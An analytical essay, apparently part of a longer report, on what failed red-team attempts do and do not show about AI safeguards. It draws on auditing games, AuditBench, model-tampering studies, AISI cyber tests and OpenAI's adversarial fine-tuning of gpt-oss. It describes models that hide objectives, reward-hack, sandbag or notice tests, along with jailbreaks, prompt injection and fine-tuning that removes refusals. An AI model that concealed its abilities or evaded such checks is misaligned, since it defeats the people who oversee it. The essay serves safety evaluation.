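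The price of accounts and the expert time needed to find an attack do not necessarily fall over time. The drop in the price of Google accounts lasted until Google penalised some of the verifications behind it. UK AISI has found universal attacks on every system it has tested, but the expert time it needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. An old estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

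This is why Clymer and colleagues propose continuing the main evaluation after release. The developer would also pay for reports of new attacks and buy up any that a novice could plausibly afford. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the proposal, suggests that a bounty programme could provide this continuous signal of risk.

Clymer and colleagues are less careful about the price of accounts, writing that developers need to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. The Google study is a good reason to doubt this, because criminals found cheaper ways past a phone check that was already in place. A developer that reran the main evaluation every week with a two-year-old price per account could badly underestimate the risk.

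When the forecast risk approaches the developer's limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might check whether this arbitrary period is short enough, by simulating a year in which a universal attack suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time for the rest of their work, so responding within a month is soon enough.

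The simulation assumes that news of such an attack doesn't change how many people try to misuse the model, which seems optimistic. People who had thought it hopeless might start trying when they heard that the safeguards had stopped working, and that would shorten the three months.

### When caution becomes "crying wolf"

Clymer and colleagues make nearly every choice conservative. Their testers can start with the easiest requests, while a real misuser needs particular answers in a particular order. The testers also learn the score of each answer they submit and can keep trying, while a misuser finds out that an answer was wrong only after losing time on it. Each choice is defensible, but the overestimates multiply. If five choices each overstate the risk by half, the final estimate is about 7.6 times too high.

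Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. In the invented example, a developer that ignored bans as a precaution would report 1.5 extra successful attacks a year. If it takes an attacker 5 hours to get an account, the correct figure is zero. The developer might needlessly withhold a useful product, and its managers might take the next warning less seriously.

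They suggest ways to make the test more realistic. The developer could penalise testers for each wrong answer they submit, as long as the testers don't already know the right one. Experts could also work out the order in which a misuser would need the answers, and testers would follow it. Assigning requests at random would be simpler, but a random order might be easier or harder than the real one, so nobody would know in which direction the result was wrong.

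Overestimating attackers' success isn't always cautious. The developer estimates uplift by subtracting the risk without any model from the risk with the protected model. Overstating how well attackers do with the protected model raises that estimate, but overstating how well they would do without any model lowers it, so a developer that used pessimistic figures throughout could get a reassuring result.

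Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year and the patience of the attackers, and for rare crimes they have few cases to draw on. The break-even price of an account is more robust than the estimate of risk, because it doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage from each. If a developer published the evasion time, the number of bans and its assumed cost per account, readers could at least substitute their own price.

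### Harms that the method doesn't cover

The method suits a slow project that needs many answers, because each answer adds to the time the attacker spends on evasion. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. If an attacker needed only one answer, and getting it took 2 hours of evasion and one account, the safeguards would delay him by only 7 hours, even if the account took 5 hours to get. Banning him afterwards would not prevent the harm he could do with that answer.

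It also works poorly if there are many routes to the same kind of harm, because no set of requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a route that is particularly easy, or close to innocent uses of the model. If testers can't get help with that route, they probably can't get help with harder ones, but the developer would need evidence that this is so.

In the uplift model, the number of attempts is fixed and an assistant affects risk only by saving time, so the model would leave out people who try only because the assistant exists. The procedure also doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't ban people who run their own copies or update the safeguards on those copies.

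Fast attacks are the other serious gap. Clymer and colleagues mostly consider harms that take days or weeks of interaction with the model, and they leave faster ones as an open problem. A developer that needs a month to respond could not interrupt an attack as fast as those in UK AISI's Zero Energy simulation, where GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day.

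## When testers without privileges do not break in

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. It notes that testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The result can also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they carry out and which tools the model can use.

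When testers without privileges do not break in, the defence may be sound, or the testers may have lacked the means to find a weakness. One way to learn which is to give them better access, more time or more money, and see whether they then find one. AI researchers have done this in several experiments, and the results sometimes changed a great deal, though none of the experiments exactly matches a real attack.

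### Searching for something hidden in a model

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an "auditing game" in which they trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of people to work out what was wrong with the model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Three of the four teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

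If the fourth team had been the only one, it would have reported finding nothing, even though the model had the objective. But four teams are too few to show how often this happens. Even if we treat the teams as interchangeable, three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

The teams also had to find and describe an objective rather than attack a system. An auditor can be confident in a wrong description, while an attacker who gets into a payment system usually knows it. Findings from auditing games about access and effort therefore apply to red teams only by analogy.

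*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replayed the game with AI agents in place of people. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A single agent already had tools for examining the model's internal workings, so the improvement seems to have come from more effort and better organisation, not deeper access. The chance that at least one of four independent agents would find the objective is about 43% (1 − 0.87⁴), but somebody would still have had to recognise the right answer.

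In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the same team two levels of access to the same models. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do during testing. One group of researchers trained five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second group, the auditors, had to identify them. For 160 person-hours, the auditors could question the models, read transcripts and examine internal signals, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbagging.

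The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few worked examples. One correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, and the auditors found the sandbagging model they had missed. They still got only two of the five right overall, because training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging and made them look as if they were.

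Nobody told the auditors between the two rounds how they had done, so they couldn't simply correct their mistakes. But by the second round they had spent more time with the models and had more experience with them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. The study also covers only one team, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models. They add that a deliberately implanted weakness may be easier to undo than one that arises naturally. Still, the auditors had worked for 160 hours without finding something that a single demonstration could bring out.

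*AuditBench* is much larger and gives less support to the idea that testers need access to a model's internals. Its 56 models were made by implanting 14 hidden behaviours, each in four ways. An AI agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counts as a success if another AI model judges any of them correct. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

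Tools that read or alter the model's internal signals helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on some others. On the models trained most robustly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. The agent could have ignored the tools but usually did not. One tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

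The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It needed more control over the model's input than a chat window gives, and it used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When tools gave the agent this control but left it to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of these tools, the agent never used it.

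One of the hidden behaviours was a bias against regulating AI. On one version of the model with this bias, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat access, in 14 of 16 with a tool that interprets internal signals, and in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that don't need those signals. So a tester who missed the bias using chat could fairly blame a lack of tools, but tools that don't need access to the internals could also have helped. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

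These figures are for one fairly small investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the main results all come from variants of a single target model. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents could do better with further work on the tools.

### Altering a model to anticipate typed attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, also shows how much testers can miss if they can only type prompts. It compares typed attacks with attacks that alter the model.

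The researchers used eight methods to make an open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another group had released, for a total of 65 models. Then they attacked each model with five typed attacks and six that altered the model or its internal signals. They used a multiple-choice biology test to measure how much of the knowledge came back. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

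The table shows the results for the original model and for the best version from three of the eight methods.

| Model | Score before any attack | After the best typed attack | After the best attack that altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

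A red team that could only type prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with representation rerouting, because the team's best attack raised the score by two percentage points. Testers who could alter the model recovered nearly all of the original model's knowledge. None of the fine-tuning took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. Only tamper attack resistance mostly withstood the fine-tuning, but it made the model's writing much less fluent.

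When a model stays on the developer's computers, its hidden knowledge is dangerous only if somebody steals the model or finds a typed attack that brings the knowledge out. The developer therefore wants to know how well the best typed attack could do, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Typed tests give a minimum for that figure. Fine-tuning gives a second figure, which can serve as a conservative estimate if it is usually at least as high as what typed attacks achieve.

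To check this, Che and colleagues used their five typed attacks as stand-ins for undiscovered attacks. For each model, they compared the most successful of the five with the more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then ran a stricter check with attacks from UK AISI that the researchers from outside the Institute could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

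The estimate was therefore too low for one model in the first check and for five in the second. That is a good record, but the 65 models are successive versions produced by applying eight methods to the same original model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. In a smaller experiment with nine models that other groups had trained or modified, mostly to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than typed attacks. Nine models were too few to show whether models more vulnerable to one kind of attack are reliably more vulnerable to the other.

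The table also shows that, on the original model, the best typed attack scored higher than the best attack that altered the model. Testers who can alter a model should therefore try typed attacks as well and report the higher score.

The estimate can also be far too high. A score of 66% after fine-tuning doesn't mean that anyone will reach 66% by typing. Seven of the eight methods ended up between 57% and 71% once the researchers had altered the model, so the estimate can hardly distinguish a method that resists typed attacks well from one that doesn't. A low score after fine-tuning would be good evidence that typed attacks won't work, but a high score leaves open whether the typed tests failed because no such attack works or because the testers hadn't thought of the right one.

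### Cheap tests with AI attackers

UK AISI also tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In these tests the model is the red team, and its main resource is computing power. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model may read and write on a task, to keep costs down and make results comparable.

The Institute varied this limit and published the results in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported on 3 July. One task, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, was to break into a simulated network called The Last Ones. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An owner who had tested this network with a limit of 10 million would never have recorded a breach, whichever of those models he used, and would have learned nothing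 about how the network would fare against the same models with a higher limit.

The Institute measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it has an 80% chance of completing, counted in human working time. On the Institute's cyber tasks, the leading models reached roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a test with a low limit is most likely to miss a model's ability to carry out elaborate attacks.

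An attacker could easily afford the higher limit. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Clymer and colleagues imagine a novice attacker with just under $30,000, who could pay for nearly 3,000 average runs if he had a model that would carry out the attack. A large token budget is therefore a privilege that real attackers could obtain, and evaluators who withhold it give their red team a smaller budget than a fairly ordinary criminal could have.

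The right size for the budget is harder to determine. In the earlier study, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add roughly 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would bring the rate to about 35%. If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, the published figure is only a minimum.

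More computing power helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI also cites results from METR suggesting that the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results, because models got stuck early and stayed stuck. Newer models make better use of it, so a budget limit that was adequate for one generation may be misleading for the next. When AISI used the larger limit instead of the smaller one, the past year's progress in cyber tasks looked about 60% steeper.

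The Institute wants evaluators to publish results for several budgets, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. Readers can also ask whether human testers were still making progress when their time ran out. Another month probably wouldn't change much for a team that ran out of ideas in the second week and then got nowhere for a month. But if the team found a promising lead on the last afternoon, its failure to break in is very weak evidence that the system is secure.

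Persistent testers may still fail to break in if the attack that would work is of a kind nobody has tried. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal attacks against the best-defended AI systems.

### What outside testers can rule out

Outside testing is still worth doing because most people who might misuse a hosted AI model have only a customer's access. If skilled testers with the same access spend a month on the product without a breach, they have at least shown that the first few things a competent person would try don't work.

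Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that access to a model's inputs and outputs, with only basic documentation, is enough for basic assurance and for finding some vulnerabilities. They also note that commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave developers with blind spots that outsiders may not share. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that outside red teams often have limited access but can notice things the company's own testers miss.

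Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit of new models would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company and had not been trained to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. Anthropic was testing its own methods, so this isn't evidence about outsiders. But it shows that an audit can be good at catching open misbehaviour even if auditors struggle with a model built to deceive them, as they did in the sandbagging game.

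The number of teams matters too. Suppose a system has an easy weakness that half of all competent teams would find in the time allowed. The chance that five independent teams all miss it is only about 3%. If only one team in ten would find the weakness, five teams will all miss it 59% of the time, and it takes about 30 teams to bring this down to 4%. Outsiders therefore need far more tests to rule out difficult breaches than easy ones.

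Real teams are less independent than this. They read the same papers, use the same tools and may have trained at the same few companies, so the thirtieth team may only repeat what the first one tried. An owner who can afford five tests would do better to hire people with different backgrounds than to hire the five most respected firms in the same field.

### Why developers withhold access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from leading AI companies. Google supported the project, and the paper unsurprisingly takes companies' worries seriously, but those worries are mostly reasonable.

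A developer that lets outsiders examine a model exposes some of its most valuable property. Somebody could steal the model, learn enough to reproduce what it can do, or tamper with it or its training data. Even an honest evaluator might reveal secrets by accident, have a password stolen, or still have working access months after the test has ended. Hurel and colleagues worry that criminals or state-sponsored groups could exploit any of this. They also say that developers restrict access because of these risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to test properly. Some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

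A good reason for withholding a privilege doesn't make the result stronger. Suppose a bank bars its testers from the payment system on the last working day of the month, because a mistake could leave thousands of people without their wages. That is a sensible decision, but the bank still doesn't know how well the system would withstand an attack on that day.

The developer's reason for withholding access doesn't change how often testers without it would break into a weak system or a strong one. Their report of no breach is therefore equally weak evidence that the system is strong, whether the developer was protecting trade secrets or avoiding paperwork. But if the developer withheld access because its own staff expected the testers to succeed, that is a reason to think the system is weak.

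A better argument for developers is that the security measures that keep testers away from the model's parameters also keep attackers away, so testers without this access are in the same position as the people the company is worried about. This argument about the threat model may well be right, but it needs evidence that the company guards its parameters well, which a test of the chatbot doesn't provide. The fine-tuning results also suggest that testers can learn something about future typed attacks by altering a model, even if no attacker will ever be able to alter it.

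Secrecy doesn't explain every limit on testers either. A larger token budget or an account that the company won't close reveals little or nothing about how the model works. More time is less clear-cut, since Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting the length of access as a security principle. But when outside evaluators get less than a week with a new model, the launch date is at least as likely an explanation as the risk of theft.

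Hurel and colleagues propose identifying the risks of each kind of sensitive access, then choosing technical, procedural or contractual protections and making either the developer or the evaluator responsible for each. A developer that finds even this too risky can have its own employees run the tests, since some of them already have the access, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of the result.

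## When testers with privileges do not break in

If testers have a privilege and still do not break in, their failure can't be blamed on lacking that privilege. In CISA's test of the water utility, the staff gave the testers a lasting foothold, and the defenders still kept them out of the control network. A critic can still argue that the testers ran out of time, or that people who knew more about industrial equipment would have got through.

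When testers with privileges fail to break in, there can be explanations other than a sound defence. The testers may not have tried hard. The owner may have granted the wrong privilege, such as a plan of the network when the testers needed a password, or set the goal so high that the testers could do serious damage without reaching it. An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The testers may also have been unlucky. To call the defence strong, the owner has to address each of these explanations, and granting one more privilege usually addresses only one.

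### Hiring and paying the red team

Clymer and colleagues deal with several of them through how their hypothetical developer hires, equips and pays its testers. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays members of the public through a bounty programme, because a more varied group will try more kinds of attack.

Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty hunters earn money only when they get a harmful request answered. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release that their own success might delay. Testers can also get bored, so the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

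The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the routine patches it would also make in normal service. If it did, the safeguards might become very good at stopping these testers without getting better at stopping anyone else.

| Explanation for no breach | What the developer does about it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too little skill | Hires proven specialists and adds a public bounty | The specialists may share the same habits |
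| Too little time or money | Matches the attacker's resources and continues testing for months after release | An attacker may be richer than the threat model assumes |
| Too little motivation | Pays for success, forbids shares and replaces weak performers | A tester with a slow but original idea may look like a weak performer |
| Safeguards fitted to these testers | Doesn't train on their attacks beyond normal patches | The patches themselves may fit these testers better than other attackers |
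| The wrong privilege | Gives at least the access and information an attacker would have | Attackers may have an advantage that nobody thought of |
| A goal set too high | Scores answers from 0 to 1 and lets testers choose which requests to attempt | The requests may not represent what attackers need |

How testers are paid and hired can't show whether the model behaves normally during the test. Clymer and colleagues treat this as a separate claim. They argue that the test closely resembles ordinary use, that a model is unlikely to have goals that helping novices cause this kind of harm would serve, and that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing.

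They wrote this in 2025, and the argument about ability has weakened the most since. One reason to doubt it is UK AISI's concern that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. Another is the sandbagging model that auditors missed for 160 hours. The argument that testing resembles ordinary use is better, because people testing a chatbot's safeguards send much the same kinds of requests as real misusers. It is less convincing for an agent in a simulated network, which may differ from a real one in many small ways.

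### Checks from research on adversarial examples

Good testers with good incentives are more likely to find a strong attack, but the owner still doesn't know whether they found one. Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem years ago and worked out some ways to spot a weak attack from its results.

An adversarial example is a picture with an imperceptible change that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against such examples, all from papers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine would hold against attackers with full access to the classifier and the defence.

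Full access is valuable mainly because it reveals the gradient, which shows how a small change to the picture would shift the classifier's answer. Seven of the nine defences made this information missing, random or misleading. Standard attacks then failed to find the pictures that could fool the classifier, though such pictures still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked despite the bad information. They beat six of the seven defences completely and one partially, without exceeding the limits the designers had set for attackers. For four of the seven, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

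The designers had therefore considered a very generous privilege, seen no serious breach, and drawn the wrong conclusion. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that would have raised suspicion, two of which are useful well beyond image research.

When testers with more access do worse than testers with less, they are using a poor attack. A privileged attacker can always ignore his privilege, so his best attack must be at least as good as an outsider's. If privileged testers breach a system in 2 of 50 attempts and outsiders breach it in 15 of 50, the owner can't quote the 4% as a measure of his defence, because anyone with the privilege could copy the outsiders and succeed about 30% of the time. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes this comparison as a typical way to distinguish a defence that works from one that only makes attacks harder to find.

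*AuditBench* contains a mild case of this. The AI agent did slightly worse with internal tools on the models most resistant to confessing, so its low success rate with those tools is poor evidence that the hidden behaviours could not be found.

The other warning sign is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on how much the tester may change the input. Someone who may change a picture as much as he likes can replace a cat with a dog, so he should be able to fool any classifier every time. If his attack works only 80% of the time, something is wrong with the attack. The success rate should also rise as the limits loosen.

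An AI developer can easily run a version of this check by switching off every safeguard, sending the model the same harmful requests and scoring the answers the same way. If the scores are still close to zero, the low scores in the main test can't be attributed to the safeguards. The model may not know the answers, or the scoring may fail to detect them. Banks have less freedom to do this in a live test, because Norges Bank forbids the control team to hand over the final flag, but they could try it in a rehearsal.

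When either check fails, the attack is at fault, and the result doesn't show that the defence is strong, though it might be. Passing both checks doesn't prove the defence is strong either, since Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case. By 2022 many researchers were nevertheless treating the five signs as a sufficient test, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They argue that some defences with the same weakness don't show the signs.

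### Defences that had faced only weak attacks

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs an attack to beat it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) attributes the standard definition to Carlini and colleagues, along with the view that testing a defence only against older attacks establishes nothing. That is slightly too harsh, because such a test does show that the old attacks no longer work, and many attackers won't bother to devise new ones. But knowledge of the defence is a privilege that, by Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume attackers have.

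Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 has repeated much of what happened earlier in research on images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than those of human experts, who still get past leading models and defences that the automated attacks could not beat. A developer who runs only the automated attacks could easily conclude that a model is strong when the attacks were just weak.

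*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web and may encounter instructions planted by an attacker. It cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who got past all eight of the defences of this kind that they examined. In the benchmark itself, the adaptive attacker knows how each defence makes its decisions but has no access to its internal parameters, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. These privileges are sensible, but ten rounds is a small number, and a defence that withstands them might still fail against an attacker allowed a hundred.

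TriShieldRAG is a three-layer defence for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers deliberately tried only a minimal adaptive attack on it, and concluded that even the defence's best case was considerably worse than the results against non-adaptive attacks had suggested. They add that a stronger attacker might do more damage.

Something similar happens with defences meant to stop people from retraining a model for harm. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams test these defences, the best hold out for only several hundred training steps. The gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because one step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps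 would be 4,800 examples.

Casper and colleagues point out that even a defence that resists thousands of training steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost tens of dollars to overcome, though the attacker also has to find suitable training data. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluations can easily make these safeguards look more durable than they are. They want researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models.

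It also helps to write down beforehand what each result would mean, because this makes an unwanted result harder to explain away. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for programs that check an agent's actions from outside the model. If these programs hold a strong attacker who knows their rules to a success rate near zero, that is evidence they improve on earlier defences. If they fail as the earlier ones did, then the published success rates weren't measuring security.

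### Training gpt-oss for harm before release

OpenAI had to interpret a test of this kind in August 2025, when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that anyone who downloads such a model can undo its safety training. The developer can't recall the copies. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month.

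Testing the model only in its released form would therefore have denied the testers a privilege that any capable attacker could obtain. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used that privilege to retrain the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity.

Their threat model was an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. The goal was to reach "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

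The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused them. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser and specialist data, including material aimed at the skill where it trailed human experts most. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

The researchers compared the results with o3, OpenAI's closed model, and three open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a score below o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below High too. The open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what an attacker could already download. The cybersecurity tests used only o3 for comparison.

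| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point higher on one test, lower on the others | Generally the most capable, often by little |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared |
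| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The privilege made a large difference on one set of long biology questions. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Someone who had tested only the released version might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked useful knowledge.

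According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then released it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like this before release.

### What the gpt-oss test left open

This study rules out the possibility that gpt-oss looked safe only because its refusals were still in place or because the testers couldn't retrain it. Lack of training skill is also not a very plausible explanation, since the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal methods. The training also makes it less likely that the model was hiding its abilities. In the sandbagging game, a single worked example was enough to bring out a hidden ability, and gpt-oss got far more than that.

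The privilege helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to train away. Browsing didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the model's problems were more general. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve its performance, and none added more than four percentage points. But they admit that they gave it fairly simple tools and that better software around the model might help. The right privilege for this test may have been such software, which an attacker could write or download later.

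They also acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might gain something by putting it back. But they found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data, so restoring the data may not easily help an attacker.

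The testers' incentives are a more obvious weakness. Clymer and colleagues want testers who gain nothing from the release, but this team worked for the company that wanted to release the model. I would not infer that they held back, and the number of things they tried suggests they didn't, but outsiders have to take that partly on trust.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers. SecureBio also tested the retrained model, but OpenAI asked the reviewers to comment on the retraining rather than repeat it, because it took so many resources.

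METR (2025) worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its published account. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight, including five of the six METR considered urgent. OpenAI counted nine. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations and declined three urgent ones. One of the three was to use stronger supporting software in all the tests, but OpenAI expected little further gain from this.

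METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were. Without knowing them, a reader can't tell whether gpt-oss narrowly missed the threshold or came nowhere near it, or whether the threshold was too high.

The comparison with other open-weight models is more reassuring. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

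The threat model excluded richer attackers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. The published copies of gpt-oss will stay the same while attackers' tools and data improve, so the 2025 result is decent evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done with the model that summer, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with it several years later.

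### Sixty attempts without a breach

Chance is the one explanation that simple arithmetic can limit. The earlier ceiling of 14% for twenty attempts is one case of a general formula. If n independent attempts each have the same probability p of a breach, the chance of no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 attempts, this gives about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

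| Attempts without a breach | Highest compatible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 4.9%, because that chance also depends on what the owner had reason to believe before the test.

A 4.9% success rate is not very reassuring if attempts take little effort. At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one breach in 14 independent attempts. If a thousand people made one attempt each, about 49 would succeed.

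OpenAI ran 30 trials for each of its simulated network tests, and no model succeeded without hints. Its main measure was whether a model would succeed at least once in 12 tries. A success rate of 9.5% per try is compatible with 30 failed trials, and would give about a 70% chance of at least one success in 12. So 30 failures alone can't rule out a fairly high score on this measure. The researchers' observations of the model's general difficulties are better evidence that its real chances were lower.

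The formula also assumes the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a team has six ideas and tries ten minor variations of each, all ten variations of an idea may fail for the same reason. The 60 attempts would then provide little more information than six independent ones, for which the upper bound is 39%.

An attacker who learns from each attempt doesn't have a constant success rate. If a system reveals one useful detail per attack and an attacker needs ten to get in, sixty testers who each try once and never compare notes will all fail. One attacker who keeps trying will get in on the eleventh attempt. The 4.9% bound is correct for people who try once, but it doesn't apply to someone who learns over repeated attempts.

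The bound doesn't cover untried methods either. If screeners catch all 60 airport testers who try to carry banned items through the passenger checkpoint, the result puts no upper bound on how often an employee could bring them in through the staff entrance.

An owner worried mainly about patient attackers may do better to pay for one 60-day attempt than for 60 one-day attempts. If the long attempt ends without a breach, the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost useless as a statistic. But the testers will have had two months to learn from their mistakes, as a patient attacker would.
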